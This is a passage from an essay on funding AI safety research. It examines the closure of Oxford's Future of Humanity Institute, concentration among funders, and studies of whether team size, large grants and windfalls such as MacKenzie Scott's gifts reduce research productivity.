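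Even so, some of the sharpest criticism of the institute comes from its own people. Sandberg concedes that they "did not invest enough in university politics and sociality", and that communication with other parts of the university sometimes went badly wrong. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior member of staff, said the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The offences themselves were small. Staff used Gmail instead of Outlook, travelled without risk assessments, and once forgot to cancel a SIM card they had bought for a guest, which left the faculty paying the monthly charges.

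A little diplomacy had worked before. Someone who joined the institute in 2011 found that colleagues saw the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant. The newcomer began meeting the administrator monthly to go through the institute's plans, and nearly everything turned out to be possible, sometimes through a procedure the institute had been ignoring. The administrator later worked through a public holiday to sort out a visa problem for a researcher's wife.

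Critics of growth could also cite part of this history. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created the programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. His resignation letter praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who put his own research ahead of relations with the university. A researcher who arrived that autumn soon went part-time, and later left altogether, to work for an organisation with a clearer strategy. Sandberg says an informal structure can't last beyond a certain size, and that the institute "somewhat failed" to replace it gracefully. Better terms from a donor would not have solved these internal problems.

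The institute may also have outgrown Oxford. In a personal post, *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), Sandberg compared Oxford to a coral reef and the institute to a fish that "grew too big for its hole". It had become larger than the faculty and employed far more non-philosophers than philosophers. According to Bostrom, Oxford said it closed the institute because the university lacked the operational capacity to manage it.

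Unrestricted money probably widened this gap. A former assistant director told Ough that the faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued ideas that might improve the world. While the institute depended on academic funders, it had to produce work the faculty respected. Once Open Philanthropy paid for most of its work, it no longer had to, and the faculty had less reason to put up with the trouble. The unrestricted terms may therefore have weakened the researchers' support at Oxford.

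Another possible cause is an offensive email about race that Bostrom wrote in 1996 and that became public in January 2023. The university suspended and investigated Bostrom, and concluded in August 2023 that he did not hold racist views. The affair can't have helped, but the freeze had begun more than two years before it. In the online discussion *FHI has shut down yesterday*, someone Oxford had consulted about the institute's future before the affair recalled that relations were already "highly dysfunctional". According to Bostrom, the university said the email played no part in its decision.

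The Global Priorities Institute, a smaller institute in the same faculty, offers a partial comparison. It studied related questions in a more conventional academic style, shared some funders with the Future of Humanity Institute, and could still recruit after that institute could not. This suggests that a smaller group, or one that was easier to deal with, could work under Oxford's rules. It also had another route for its money, since Open Philanthropy recommended grants of £2.4 million to it partly through an outside charity. But the Global Priorities Institute closed too, at the end of July 2025. If Oxford's rules were to blame there too, the case against the Future of Humanity Institute's managers would be weaker.

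The most plausible account combines all three explanations. Oxford's rules had always caused delays, which the institute could work around while it was small and someone maintained good relations with the administrators. It then grew until its hiring and grants overwhelmed the faculty, and its leaders put too little effort into a relationship that now needed more. If so, the size of the 2018 grant mattered, and the terms alone don't explain what happened. But the grant seems to have caused harm through the host institution, and there is little sign that meetings and managers had slowed the researchers down. Sandberg concludes that long-term money with fewer limits on what it can be used to study is worth more than a large sum.

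### Few funders and long waits

Donors can cause delays as well. By one estimate from early 2025, more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures through Coefficient Giving, and many organisations got about 80% of their budgets from it. When one funder provides this much, restrictions on what it funds affect the whole field. Good Ventures is a private foundation, so it can't pay for political campaigns and can do little to support lobbying. It had also stopped funding several kinds of work, including many think tanks that were Republican-leaning or based outside the United States, research on whether AI systems might be sentient, and groups associated with LessWrong.

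Each of these choices may have been sensible, but together they meant that a group in one of these categories could lose most of its income at once. Coefficient Giving has estimated that the projects it recommends to other donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. It has an interest in attracting other donors, so the estimate deserves some caution, but the reason behind it is plausible: the best projects that a dominant funder can't support will often have no one else to ask.

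An unrestricted grant also gives a group less freedom when only one funder can renew it, because the group will probably spend the money on things that funder approves of. A scientist who lost a Howard Hughes appointment had two years to adjust and could apply to the NIH, a far larger funder. An AI safety group that loses Coefficient Giving's support may have no comparable funder to apply to. Long grants would help such a group more than a lack of restrictions alone.

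The number of people who can approve grants is also small. In early 2026, perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world were seriously evaluating AI safety grants. Longview Philanthropy, the field's second-largest adviser to donors, had six AI grantmakers in November 2025. Applicants waiting for a decision can't tell whether silence means rejection, and good candidates take other jobs in the meantime.

Funders' decision times vary enormously, though the available figures don't all measure the same thing:

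| Funder | Time | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| FTX Future Fund, 2022 | usually within 72 hours | checking a grant that a regrantor had proposed |
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | 12 days | first conversation to approval of an initial $10 million, in one case |
| Howard Hughes, as described in 2011 | six weeks | deciding whether to renew a scientist |
| NIH, as described in 2011 | at least three months | reviewing an application |

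Coefficient Giving chose to publicise its twelve days as an example of speed, so other applicants may well wait longer, even though there are now fewer approval steps. None of the figures includes the time between approval and payment, which is when the Future of Humanity Institute's 308 emails were sent.

A fast decision also helps little if the money is unreliable. The FTX Future Fund's grantees got quick answers, but after FTX collapsed, those still owed money were worse off than people who had waited three months for a federal grant. A team about to sign two-year contracts may need certainty about next year's funding more than an answer this week.

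The new donors from Anthropic could make funding less concentrated and shorten the queues for it. An individual donor can support lobbying and controversial advocacy that a foundation has to avoid, and doesn't need anyone else's approval. In early 2026 several people in the movement were setting up services to help these donors find projects and make small grants quickly. But many of the donors will hold shares in the same company, so they may share some blind spots and all lose wealth at the same time.

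Donors may also take a long time to decide. Donor-advised funds in the United States held more than $326 billion in the 2024 financial year, and over a third of the accounts make no grants in a given year. A team that needs to make payroll in March can't use money that is still in one of those accounts.

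## Whether output per person falls as teams grow

Critics of growth and people who fear a shortage of money disagree about whether each person gets less done as a team grows. Psychologists began measuring this in the nineteenth century with simple tasks. Other researchers have since counted the papers, citations and administrators of teams that do more complicated work.

### Ropes and shouting

In the 1880s Max Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, had young men pull on a rope attached to a force gauge. A man pulling alone averaged about 85 kilograms. In groups of seven each man averaged about 65, and in groups of fourteen about 61. Fourteen men together therefore pulled about ten times as hard as one. Psychologists call this fall in the average contribution the Ringelmann effect.

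Ringelmann couldn't tell whether the men in groups tried less hard or pulled at slightly different moments. In 1974 Alan Ingham and colleagues separated the two explanations by blindfolding volunteers and putting them at the front of the rope, with assistants behind who only pretended to pull. Volunteers pulled about 10% less hard than they did alone when they believed one other person was helping, and about 15% less hard when they believed two were. Further imaginary helpers made almost no difference. Poor coordination can't explain these losses, because nobody else was pulling.

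Bibb Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins used the same method with shouting in 1979. In real groups of six, each person made about 36% as much noise as when alone. People who only believed five others were shouting with them made about 74% as much. Reduced effort, which psychologists call social loafing, therefore explains 26 percentage points of the loss, and poor coordination explains the other 38.

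Most volunteers in such experiments are strangers doing a pointless task for a few minutes. People loaf less when others can identify their contribution and when they care about the result, and they may work harder to make up for colleagues they expect to do badly. In Ingham's experiment, most of the loss of effort appeared by the third person, so a team of six has probably already lost most of that effort. These experiments therefore give little reason to expect committed researchers to try less hard in a team of 40 than in a team of six. The larger team may well coordinate worse, but experiments on shouting in unison are a poor guide to how much worse.

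### Papers per person

One of the most useful studies of research teams is *Research groups*, by Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015). They emailed 2,849 heads of biology groups at British universities, asked how many people each employed, and looked up the papers each had published over five years. They got 398 usable replies, about 14%. The average group had 7.3 members, including its leader, and had published 22 papers.

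Larger groups published more papers, but not in proportion to their size. In the first curve Cook and colleagues fitted, the number of papers rises with group size to the power of 0.57. A group twice as large therefore publishes about 48% more papers, which is about a quarter fewer per person.

Critics of growth could cite this as evidence that larger groups are less efficient, but Cook and colleagues found a better explanation. They fitted a straight line to the same data:

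papers in five years = 10.1 + 1.9m

Here m is the number of people in the group besides the leader. More complicated curves fitted no better. The line gives these results:

| Group size, with leader | Papers | Papers per person | Papers added by each extra member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 | 10.1 | |
| 6 | 19.6 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| 12 | 31.0 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 30 | 65.2 | 2.2 | 1.9 |

Papers per person fall as a team grows because the leader's ten or so papers are averaged over more people. The thirtieth member adds as many papers as the second, so there is no sign that meetings or management slow anyone down.

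Output also depends on who joins. Each postdoctoral researcher added about 3.5 papers in five years, and each doctoral student about 1.5. Larger groups' papers appeared in slightly more prominent journals and attracted slightly more citations, though group size explained only about 2% of the variation in either.

The study has serious weaknesses. Leaders gave their group's size for a single day, after most of the papers had come out. A group that publishes well can attract money and then staff, which would make extra members look more productive than they are. Leaders of small or unproductive groups may have been less likely to reply. The papers had 9.3 authors on average, so a group can get credit for work done mostly elsewhere. However, counting only papers on which the leader was first or last author gave nearly the same curve. Group size explained less than a fifth of the variation in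 the number of papers, and groups of the same size often differed widely.

Other researchers disagree about how output changes with team size. The review *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research* classified 12 studies of research teams. Three found that output rises less than proportionally with size, three more than proportionally, and three proportionally. Two found that productivity rises and then falls as teams grow, and one was unclear. However, nine of 13 studies of whole universities and institutes found that larger ones produced more relative to their size. Perhaps sharing equipment and services helps at that scale.

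Another review, *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants*, found that groups seem to need about five to eight members to work well, and found no conclusive evidence that growing further helps. *Rate of publication hastens, but number of publications slows academic promotion* (2022) estimated that professors' output peaks at a group size somewhere above six. But at most about a tenth of the professors worked in groups of six or more, so the data provide very little evidence about output beyond the peak.

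### Larger grants

A team can receive more money without hiring anyone, so the effect of grant size is a slightly different question from the effect of team size. In *Big Science vs. Little Science*, Fortin and Currie (2013) studied 374 Canadian researchers in animal biology, chemistry, and ecology and evolution. They compared each researcher's main federal research grant over four years with the papers they published and the citations those papers later received.

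Researchers with grants twice as large published about 31% more papers in ecology, 32% more in animal biology and 79% more in chemistry. But funding explained only between 3% and 28% of the differences between researchers, depending on the measure. Citations in chemistry may have risen in proportion to funding or faster, but the data were inconclusive.

A donor hoping for one great discovery might care more about a researcher's best paper than about their total output. Fortin and Currie estimated that the best paper of a researcher with twice the average funding would have 58% more citations than that of an average recipient. But the same money could support two average recipients. Because luck and talent vary so much, the better of their two best papers would usually do well, and on average the better-funded researcher's best paper received 14% fewer citations than that paper.

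Fortin and Currie's most relevant result is that researchers whose grants grew in the next four years did not publish more, on average, than before. This suggests that extra money often achieves little, though not that it does harm. The Canadian grants were modest by American standards, and apart from a few public programmes, they had no data on the recipients' other income. Four years may also be too short, since the Howard Hughes biologists pulled ahead only after four or five.

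A newer study, *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics* (2023), measured new topics in the life sciences rather than papers. Researchers with larger grants produced more new topics, but the smallest grants produced the most per yen. Smaller grants may let people take more risks, or they may support a wider variety of work. The results of both studies favour spreading money over many researchers, but they provide little evidence on whether a particular team slows down after a large gift.

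Diminishing returns also appear in urgent work. *Faster alone vs. further together* (2026) examined about 1.5 million papers written in response to crises. Papers with more authors had more impact, but the gain followed a logarithmic curve, so going from 10 authors to 20 adds only as much as going from 2 to 4. How quickly the gains shrank varied a lot between crises.

Splitting a large team into independent groups may not avoid this problem. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which researchers must spend time absorbing other people's results before they can add new ones. In this model, when everyone can see all the results, knowledge advances at a rate proportional to the square root of the number of researchers. If that held for small numbers, 40 people would advance about 2.6 times as fast as six, with nearly seven times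 the staff. The model describes a whole research community, so the same loss would occur if the 40 worked in eight separate organisations and all tried to keep up with one another's results. The model leaves out almost everything else about real research, including management.

### Disruption and development

A count of papers gives one that opens a new field the same weight as one that makes a minor refinement. In *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), Wu, Wang and Evans tried to distinguish the two by analysing more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. The paper, a later version of which appeared in *Nature* in 2019, became one of the best-known arguments for small teams.

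Their measure, the disruption index, depends on what later papers cite. Suppose a new paper makes the work it built on less relevant. Later researchers will tend to cite the new paper without its references, that is, without the older papers it cited. If the new paper mainly extends the older work, they will tend to cite both. The formula is

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite the new paper and at least one of those references, and R is the number that cite at least one of them but not the new paper. If F is 10, B is 4 and R is 6, then D = (10 − 4) / 20 = 0.3. The index runs from −1, for work that purely develops earlier ideas, to 1, for work that completely replaces them.

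Wu and colleagues found that larger teams' papers received more citations but had lower disruption scores. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to produce a paper in the most cited 5%, and 72% more likely to produce one in the most disruptive 5%. Part of the difference in disruption arose because different scientists do different kinds of work. But nearly two thirds of it remained when they compared each scientist's small-team and large-team papers and controlled for subject.

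Wu and colleagues found that among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged funding from several large government agencies, small teams were no more disruptive than large ones. They suggested that reviewers may choose safe proposals, that applicants may tailor proposals to them, or that a funded plan ties a small team to its original idea. If so, a grant can remove a small team's advantage even if the team doesn't grow. This fits the view that a grant's terms matter more than its size, though agencies may also have picked small teams that were already doing cautious work.

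### Disputes over the index

The index has a technical problem that could distort any comparison of large and small teams. Suppose the authors of the paper in the example had listed one more reference, a popular older work. Of the ten papers that had cited only the new paper, two also cite the older work, as do 20 papers that cite nothing else in the example. The new paper's ideas are the same, but its score falls from 0.30 to 0.05:

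| Later papers citing | Original list | One more reference |
|---|---|---|
| the new paper only | 10 | 8 |
| the new paper and a reference | 4 | 6 |
| a reference only | 6 | 26 |
| Disruption index | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Larger teams tend to list more references, which alone may lower their scores on the disruption index. Teams and reference lists have also both grown over time. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) report in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* that the average article in Nature listed 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. When they analysed 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015 and adjusted for the year and the number of references and citations, larger teams were slightly more disruptive. The difference between 2 authors and 25 was 0.09 standard deviations, where a standard deviation is a typical distance between a score and the average.

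Lingfei Wu, one of the three people behind the small-team finding, answered this criticism with two other colleagues in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025). Petersen and colleagues had counted only citations from a paper's first five years, and small teams' work often takes longer to attract attention. Lin, Li and Wu scored 676,831 papers from 2005 after five years and again after twenty. Larger teams looked more disruptive at five years but less disruptive at twenty. This is a good argument against measuring disruption over only a few years, but it doesn't show that the difference between small and large teams is big.

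Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, ran 320 versions of the calculation, covering the choices made by both sides. They then kept the 60 they considered most defensible, which compared papers by the same author, adjusted for citation counts, and followed papers for at least ten years. In 58 of the 60, larger teams were less disruptive by a statistically significant amount. But each extra author lowered the disruption score by only about 0.009 standard deviations on average. Teams of two and seven differed by about 0.05 standard deviations, far less than the gap of 0.30 between a typical author and one at the edge of the most disruptive tenth. The 108,322 papers studied came mostly from biology and medicine.

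*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) reopened the argument in October. Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until teams of every size had similar reference lists. Disruption then rose with team size. They also proposed a new index that scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. On this index, single authors average 0.19 and teams of ten or more average 0.25. The new index ranks a random Nobel Prize-winning paper above a random ordinary one about 98% of the time, compared with 73% for the old index.

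Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. They objected that many great papers develop earlier work, so ranking prizewinners highly doesn't prove that an index measures disruption. Their example is a Nobel-winning paper that reported a new state of matter in sodium atoms soon after another team had produced it in rubidium. The paper scores −0.55 on the old index and +0.61 on the new one.

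Much of the disagreement comes from how the new index is calculated. Suppose 100 later papers cite a famous paper, and only 40 papers cite one of its minor references. Even if all 40 also cite the famous paper, its score against that reference is (60 − 40) / 100, or 0.2. A reference with fewer than half as many citations as the paper itself cannot produce a negative score. Most references are minor, so a highly cited paper will usually get a high average on the new index whatever it contributed. Lin and colleagues also found that, among papers with equally long reference lists, those by several authors were more likely to be strongly developmental than those by one author. This supports the part of the original claim that says larger teams produce more developmental work, but they could do so without producing less disruptive work.

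A separate dispute concerns faulty data. In 2023 a much-publicised paper in Nature used the same index to argue that science as a whole had become less disruptive since 1945. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, traced most of the decline to papers whose references were missing from the database. Any cited paper with no recorded references automatically scores 1, because B and R are both zero. They checked 100 such papers and found that 93 did cite earlier work. Missing references are more common among older papers, which also tend to have fewer authors, so the same fault could make small teams look more disruptive than they are.

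Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) defended their original finding in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*. They looked for the same 100 papers in the database they had used and found 48, 45 of them with properly recorded references. They also found a significant decline when they used their critics' statistical model. Nature published both sides on 12 August 2026. VUB, the Brussels university where the critics work, announced that almost the entire decline disappears once the critics correct the errors, while INSEAD, Park's business school, announced that the decline remains large. Leibel and Bornmann used only papers with complete records and at least ten references, so missing references can't explain the small effect of team size they found.

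In the most careful comparison, therefore, small teams have at most a tiny advantage in disruption. All of these studies measure team size by the number of authors on a paper, not the number of staff in an organisation. By this measure, an institute of 40 people who write in groups of three is a collection of small teams, and a group of four that joins a large collaboration is part of a large team. Even if small teams did have an important advantage, a growing organisation might keep it by having only a few people work on each paper.

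### Administrators and departments

Critics of growth complain about the number of managers as well as the output of researchers. In a 1970 study of 53 American state agencies that helped people find jobs and paid unemployment benefits, the sociologist Peter Blau found that administrators made up a smaller share of staff in the larger agencies. Larger agencies had more kinds of job, more departments and more levels of hierarchy, and needed extra administrators to coordinate them, but each further increase in size added fewer of these divisions.

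Blau's explanation was that supervisors in large agencies could each look after more people, partly because many of those people did the same work. In Williamson's model every manager has the same number of subordinates, so managers' share of the staff rises slightly as the hierarchy gets taller. Blau found much the same pattern in the agencies' roughly 1,200 local offices, where larger offices had more divisions and a smaller share of administrative staff, but these offices did routine work too. Most people on a research team do different work from their colleagues, so a research manager may not be able to supervise twice as many of them.

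Bureaucracy can also increase while the share of administrators falls. If a team grows from six people with one administrator to 40 people with five, the share falls from 17% to 12.5%, but a researcher may now need approval from several administrators. Blau counted administrators but not the hours other staff spent filling in forms. The study also compared agencies of different sizes at one time, which may not show what happens to a single agency as it grows.

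Not all studies of other public and nonprofit bodies support Blau's finding. Theodore Anderson and Seymour Warkov found in 1961 that, among American veterans' hospitals of the same type, larger ones had a smaller share of administrators, but that hospitals treating a wider range of illnesses had a larger share. In 1955, Frederic Terrien and Donald Mills had found that larger California school districts had a larger share of administrators. The hospital result suggests that adding a new kind of work creates more administration than doing more of the old kind. Charities' accounts are hard to use for this purpose because, as Bridgespan found, charities often underreport their overhead.

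For a team with a temporary grant, the effects of shrinking may matter more than the effects of growing. John Freeman and Michael Hannan followed California school districts over time and reported in 1975 that growing districts added both teachers and support staff, including administrators. Shrinking districts lost teachers but did not cut support staff to match. If charities behave the same way, a team that expands on a two-year grant and then loses it could end up with a larger share of administrators than it started with.

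### From six people to forty

Cook's line gives a rough idea of what might happen when a research group grows from six people to 40. If one leader supervises all 39 others, the group's output over five years rises from about 20 papers to 84, but papers per person fall from 3.3 to 2.1. If the new staff include five more leaders as productive as the first, the group produces about 125 papers, or 3.1 per person. These figures extrapolate beyond the survey, whose largest group had 31 people, and Cook and colleagues warned that hiring more leaders would probably lower their average quality. But the calculation suggests that a donor should ask how many of a team's planned hires can lead research, as well as how many people it will employ.

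The figures also depend on how biologists work. Each doctoral student usually has a separate project and needs to produce papers from it, so 20 students can add papers without agreeing about much. Paper counts also don't measure the harm from scaling too early. If a safety group hires 34 people to pursue the wrong approach, each may publish at the usual rate while the group makes no progress toward its goal.

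Large teams may also make that mistake more often. Wu and colleagues found that large teams draw more on recent, popular papers, while small teams draw more on older, less popular ones. This result doesn't depend on the disruption index. It is a reason to keep several small teams on different approaches inside a growing group, although some research needs many people or expensive equipment. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) gives telescopes, supercomputers and large databases as examples.

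Papers and citations are poor measures of safety work. An evaluation that leads a company to delay a dangerous model may produce one report that few academics cite. A widely cited paper may make AI systems more capable without making them safer. And a researcher who shows within six months that a promising method doesn't work may publish nothing, but could save other researchers years of work.

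## Whether the money itself causes the slowdown

A team's work can slow down after a large grant without the grant being the cause. Donors tend to choose teams that have just had an unusually good year, and most of those teams would have done worse the next year anyway, without a grant. Even a perfect measure of a team's work wouldn't show why it had slowed down.

### Why a worse year usually follows a very good one

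A team's results depend partly on things that last, such as the ability of its staff, and partly on luck, such as whether a risky experiment works. Teams with the best recent results tend to be both able and lucky. Their ability mostly carries over into the next year but their luck doesn't, so exceptional results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

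Suppose half the variation in teams' yearly results comes from ability and half from luck, both follow a bell curve, and each team's luck starts afresh every year. The average team produces 10 units of work a year, with a standard deviation of 3 units. A donor picks a team two standard deviations above average, which means it has just produced 16 units. Its expected result for the next year is

S₂ = r × S₁

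S₁ is the team's score this year and S₂ is its expected score next year, both in standard deviations above average, and r is the share of the variation that comes from ability. If r is 0.5, the team's expected score next year is 1, which is 13 units. That is almost a fifth less than this year's output, even if the grant has no effect.

The fall is larger if luck matters more:

| Share of variation due to luck | Expected score next year | Expected output next year | Chance of doing worse than this year |
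|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 | 14.8 units | 75% |
| 50% | 1.0 | 13 units | 88% |
| 80% | 0.4 | 11.2 units | 95% |

Luck's share in AI safety research is unknown, but it is probably large for a group whose reputation rests on one or two papers.

Regression to the mean can also hide a real benefit. If the grant raises the team's output by half a standard deviation, the team still falls from 2 to 1.5. If the grant lowers output by the same amount, the team falls to 0.5. The grant can seem harmful in both cases because people compare the team with its best year. The right comparison is with a score of 1, which equally successful teams would average without a grant.

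A longer track record makes the problem smaller. If a team has averaged a score of 2 over three years, luck probably accounts for less of that score, and the team's expected score for the fourth year is 1.5. The timing of a decline also helps to identify its cause. In the earlier example, the expected score falls to 1 in the first year and then stays there. If a team keeps getting worse for three or four years, something other than luck is probably responsible, though it needn't be the grant.

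Luck also can't explain why staff would spend more hours in meetings. The history of a single group, such as the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, may show whether its staff did, but not how much the group would have produced without its grants.

The same effect makes emergency grants look more useful than they are. A charity that gets help after its worst year will usually do better the next year, whether or not the help worked.

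### MacKenzie Scott's gifts

The most extensive evidence on sudden money comes from the gifts of the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott. In five years, Scott gave more than $19 billion to over 2,000 organisations, with few or no conditions on how or when they spent it. Many of the gifts came as a surprise. *Breaking the Mold* (Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues, 2025) reports the final results of a three-year study of the recipients by the Center for Effective Philanthropy, a nonprofit that advises donors.

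In the summer of 2024, 813 of 1,894 eligible recipients (43%) answered the survey. Their median gift was $5 million, equal to 77% of the previous year's budget, so most of these gifts count as large funding here. But the median recipient already had 50 staff and a $7 million budget, which makes it much bigger than the teams critics of growth usually have in mind.

Most recipients spent the money gradually. Those who had received gifts in 2020 had spent a median of 60% by the time of the survey, and only 15% of all recipients had spent everything. Many were in effect using a one-time gift as steady income over several years. According to tax filings, the median recipient's yearly spending had grown by nearly 50% two years after the gift, compared with about 25% at similar charities that received nothing from Scott. The recipients also had about twice as many months of expenses in reserve.

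About two thirds of the charities used Scott's gift to hire people, but the median number of staff added was two. For a charity with 50 staff, that is an increase of 4%. Almost all of those who hired had kept the new positions, and a quarter had expanded further. Large gifts evidently don't always lead to a hiring rush. However, leaders counted only staff hired with Scott's money. This would leave out anyone hired with income freed up by using the gift to cover existing costs.

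A more plausible worry is that large gifts dilute focus, since 61% of the organisations had spent or planned to spend part of the gift on new programmes. Of the leaders who reported on such programmes, 56% called them very successful, 18% somewhat successful, and fewer than 1% unsuccessful, while 26% said it was too early to tell. That failure rate is implausibly low, and many leaders had little evidence to go on. About a third of the organisations collected no information about how the gift affected the people they served. The rest most often just counted those people, and only 2% ran a randomised trial.

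About 81% of leaders said they had met no challenges with the gift, 17% had met minor ones, and 2% had met a major one. Asked about continuing the work after the money ran out, 21% expected some difficulty in covering the costs and 7% expected a lot. This may be because growth can use up a gift within a few years. For a charity with a $7 million budget, an extra 25 percentage points of growth costs $1.75 million a year, which a $5 million gift can cover for less than three years.

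People on the shortage side of the argument have sometimes overstated these results. Simkoff and Countryman-Quiroz (2026) wrote in *AI's new millionaires want to disrupt philanthropy*, a Fortune commentary, that 90% of recipients had reported benefits including reduced staff burnout. In the survey, just over a third of leaders said the gift had reduced their own burnout.

The bigger problem is that recipients were reporting on themselves. Someone who has unexpectedly received $5 million is likely to speak well of the experience, and may not notice or admit that the organisation has become slower. Smith Arrillaga and colleagues could check whether large or foreign charities were less likely to reply, but could not check this for charities in trouble. The Center for Effective Philanthropy had also received $10 million from Scott, though other donors paid for the study.

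The tax filings are more objective, but the comparison is rough. Figures for the similar charities all cover 2020 to 2023, while each recipient's figures start the year before its own gift, so the pandemic and inflation may have affected the two groups at different stages. The number of recipients with data also falls from 1,087 in the starting year to 512 two years after the gift. Scott's team looked for charities with stable finances, good track records and experienced leaders, and such charities might have outgrown their peers without the gifts.

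None of these findings measures output per person or per dollar. If a charity spends 50% more and helps 30% more people, its leader can truthfully report success even though each dollar achieves 13% less. So the study is better evidence against the fear that large gifts usually wreck charities than against the claim that such gifts slow charities down.

Some donors still hold that fear. In a separate survey of 243 foundation leaders, 36% said one of the main drawbacks of Scott's approach was that some recipients couldn't handle such large sums. One wrote, "I've seen many organizations killed by the large gift", while another, with 22 years' experience, thought most handled large gifts well. Neither could say how those organisations would have fared without the money.

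### British lottery grants

Rejected applicants make a better comparison group than charities that never applied because, like the recipients, they wanted the money and had plans for it. *Do grants to charities crowd out other income?* (Andreoni, Payne and Smith, 2014) studied 5,071 applications to a programme that gave National Lottery money to British charities. Committees decided on the applications between September 2002 and February 2006 and accepted about 61% of them. The average award was about £151,000, payable over up to three years.

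For many small charities, the grant was worth more than twice their yearly income. Most applicants also proposed new activities rather than expanding existing ones, so the grants should have carried some risk of dilution.

Andreoni and colleagues compared how much income changed after the grant decision at charities that won a grant and at charities that were rejected. Suppose income rises from £60,000 to £96,000 at a charity that won a grant, and from £60,000 to £64,000 at a similar charity that was rejected. The estimated effect of the grant is the difference between the two increases, £32,000. If both charities applied after an unusually good year, income at both should fall back towards its usual level, and subtracting one change from the other removes that effect. The two groups' incomes had grown at about the same rate before the decision, which makes the comparison more credible.

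Successful applicants might still have been better in ways that affected their later growth. Assessors scored every application on seven criteria, but the committees didn't have to follow the scores, so some low-scoring charities got grants while higher-scoring ones didn't. Andreoni and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only borderline charities, whose scores fell in a range where the same meeting had accepted some applicants and rejected others. They also compared below-average scorers that had succeeded, often at meetings with little competition, with above-average scorers that had failed, often at meetings with strong competition. The average effect hardly changed in either test, though a committee could have known something about a charity's prospects that the scores didn't reflect.

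Grants raised income by about 25% on average over the following years, with large differences by size:

| Charity's yearly income | Median income before grant | Median grant | Effect on yearly income |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 to £100,000 | £54,143 | £119,785 | up about 50% |
| £100,000 to £1 million | £278,864 | £140,000 | up about 20% |
| £1 million to £5 million | £2.1 million | £165,741 | no clear effect |
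| over £5 million | £26.6 million | £139,907 | no clear effect |

Spending rose too, so the charities weren't simply saving the money. For the small charities in the table's first row, each pound of grant raised total income by about a pound over five years, which means other donors did not give noticeably less. But almost 90% of the increase came in the first three years, when the lottery was still paying, and many of these charities probably shrank again afterwards.

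Successful applicants also seemed more likely to survive. After adjusting for other differences, Andreoni and colleagues estimated that funded charities stopped reporting their accounts, a likely sign of closure, at a rate about 27% lower than that of unsuccessful applicants. Without the adjustment, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. If large grants often destroyed small charities, one would expect funded charities to close more often.

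But the study measured only income, spending and survival. Andreoni and colleagues had no data on how many people the charities helped, how good the help was, how long the work took, or how much of the work was management. A charity that doubled its budget without helping more people would look like a success in these figures.

### Charities with more money than they need

A charity may also keep a windfall for years. In *Agency Problems of Excess Endowment Holdings in Not-for-Profit Firms*, Core, Guay and Verdi (2006) studied what charities do when they hold unusually large amounts of cash and investments, using the tax filings of 8,727 American nonprofits from 1992 to 2001. They predicted a normal level of savings, relative to yearly spending, for each nonprofit from its size, income variability, ability to borrow, field and state. They called anything above that level an excess endowment.

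A charity can have good reasons for excess savings. It may be saving for a new building, or its donors may watch it so closely that they trust it with more money. But its managers may also be using the money for their own benefit, through higher pay or an easier life, which economists call an agency problem.

Core and colleagues thought the evidence pointed towards agency problems. Of the charities that entered the top quarter for excess savings, 62% were still there five years later, and most charities with lasting excess savings didn't grow much faster than others. Charities in the top quarter spent 1.77 percentage points less of their budgets on programmes, or $177,000 less for a charity that spends $10 million a year. They also paid their chief executives about 8% more.

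The sum is small and may not be waste. Wealthy charities may need more people to manage their investments, and a good manager may both build up savings and earn higher pay. The share of spending that goes to programmes is also a poor measure of results, as Bridgespan's work on overhead showed. More than 60% of the records came from health and education organisations, which are very different from a ten-person research team.

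The findings also depend heavily on the method. In *A Replication of “Agency Problems of Excess Endowment Holdings in Not-for-profit Firms”*, Calabrese and Gupta (2019) reproduced the result on pay with the original model. When they changed the model to fit the theory better, the results reversed, and excess savings went with more spending on programmes and lower pay. These findings aren't good evidence that spare money makes charities better or worse.

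### Spare money and early hiring in business

Firms sometimes receive windfalls that have little to do with their recent performance, which reduces the problem of selection. Core and colleagues describe a 1994 study by Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer of eleven firms that gained a lot of cash from legal settlements. The researchers judged that these firms invested too much and bought too many other companies. But the sample was small, and a much larger 1999 study found only modest evidence that firms with excess cash spent more on new projects and acquisitions.

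A moderate amount of spare money may be better than very little or a lot. Nohria and Gulati's *Is slack good or bad for innovation?* (1996) studied 264 departments of two multinational companies and argued that innovation first rises with slack (spare resources) and then falls. Slack lets people try more ideas, but it also makes them less disciplined about the projects they have started.

To see how these effects can combine, suppose a department that runs n experiments completes, on average, a fraction 1 − n/10 of them. It completes 1.6 if it runs two, 2.5 if it runs five, and 1.6 again if it runs eight. Funding three more experiments would therefore increase the number completed by a department running two, but reduce it for one already running five.

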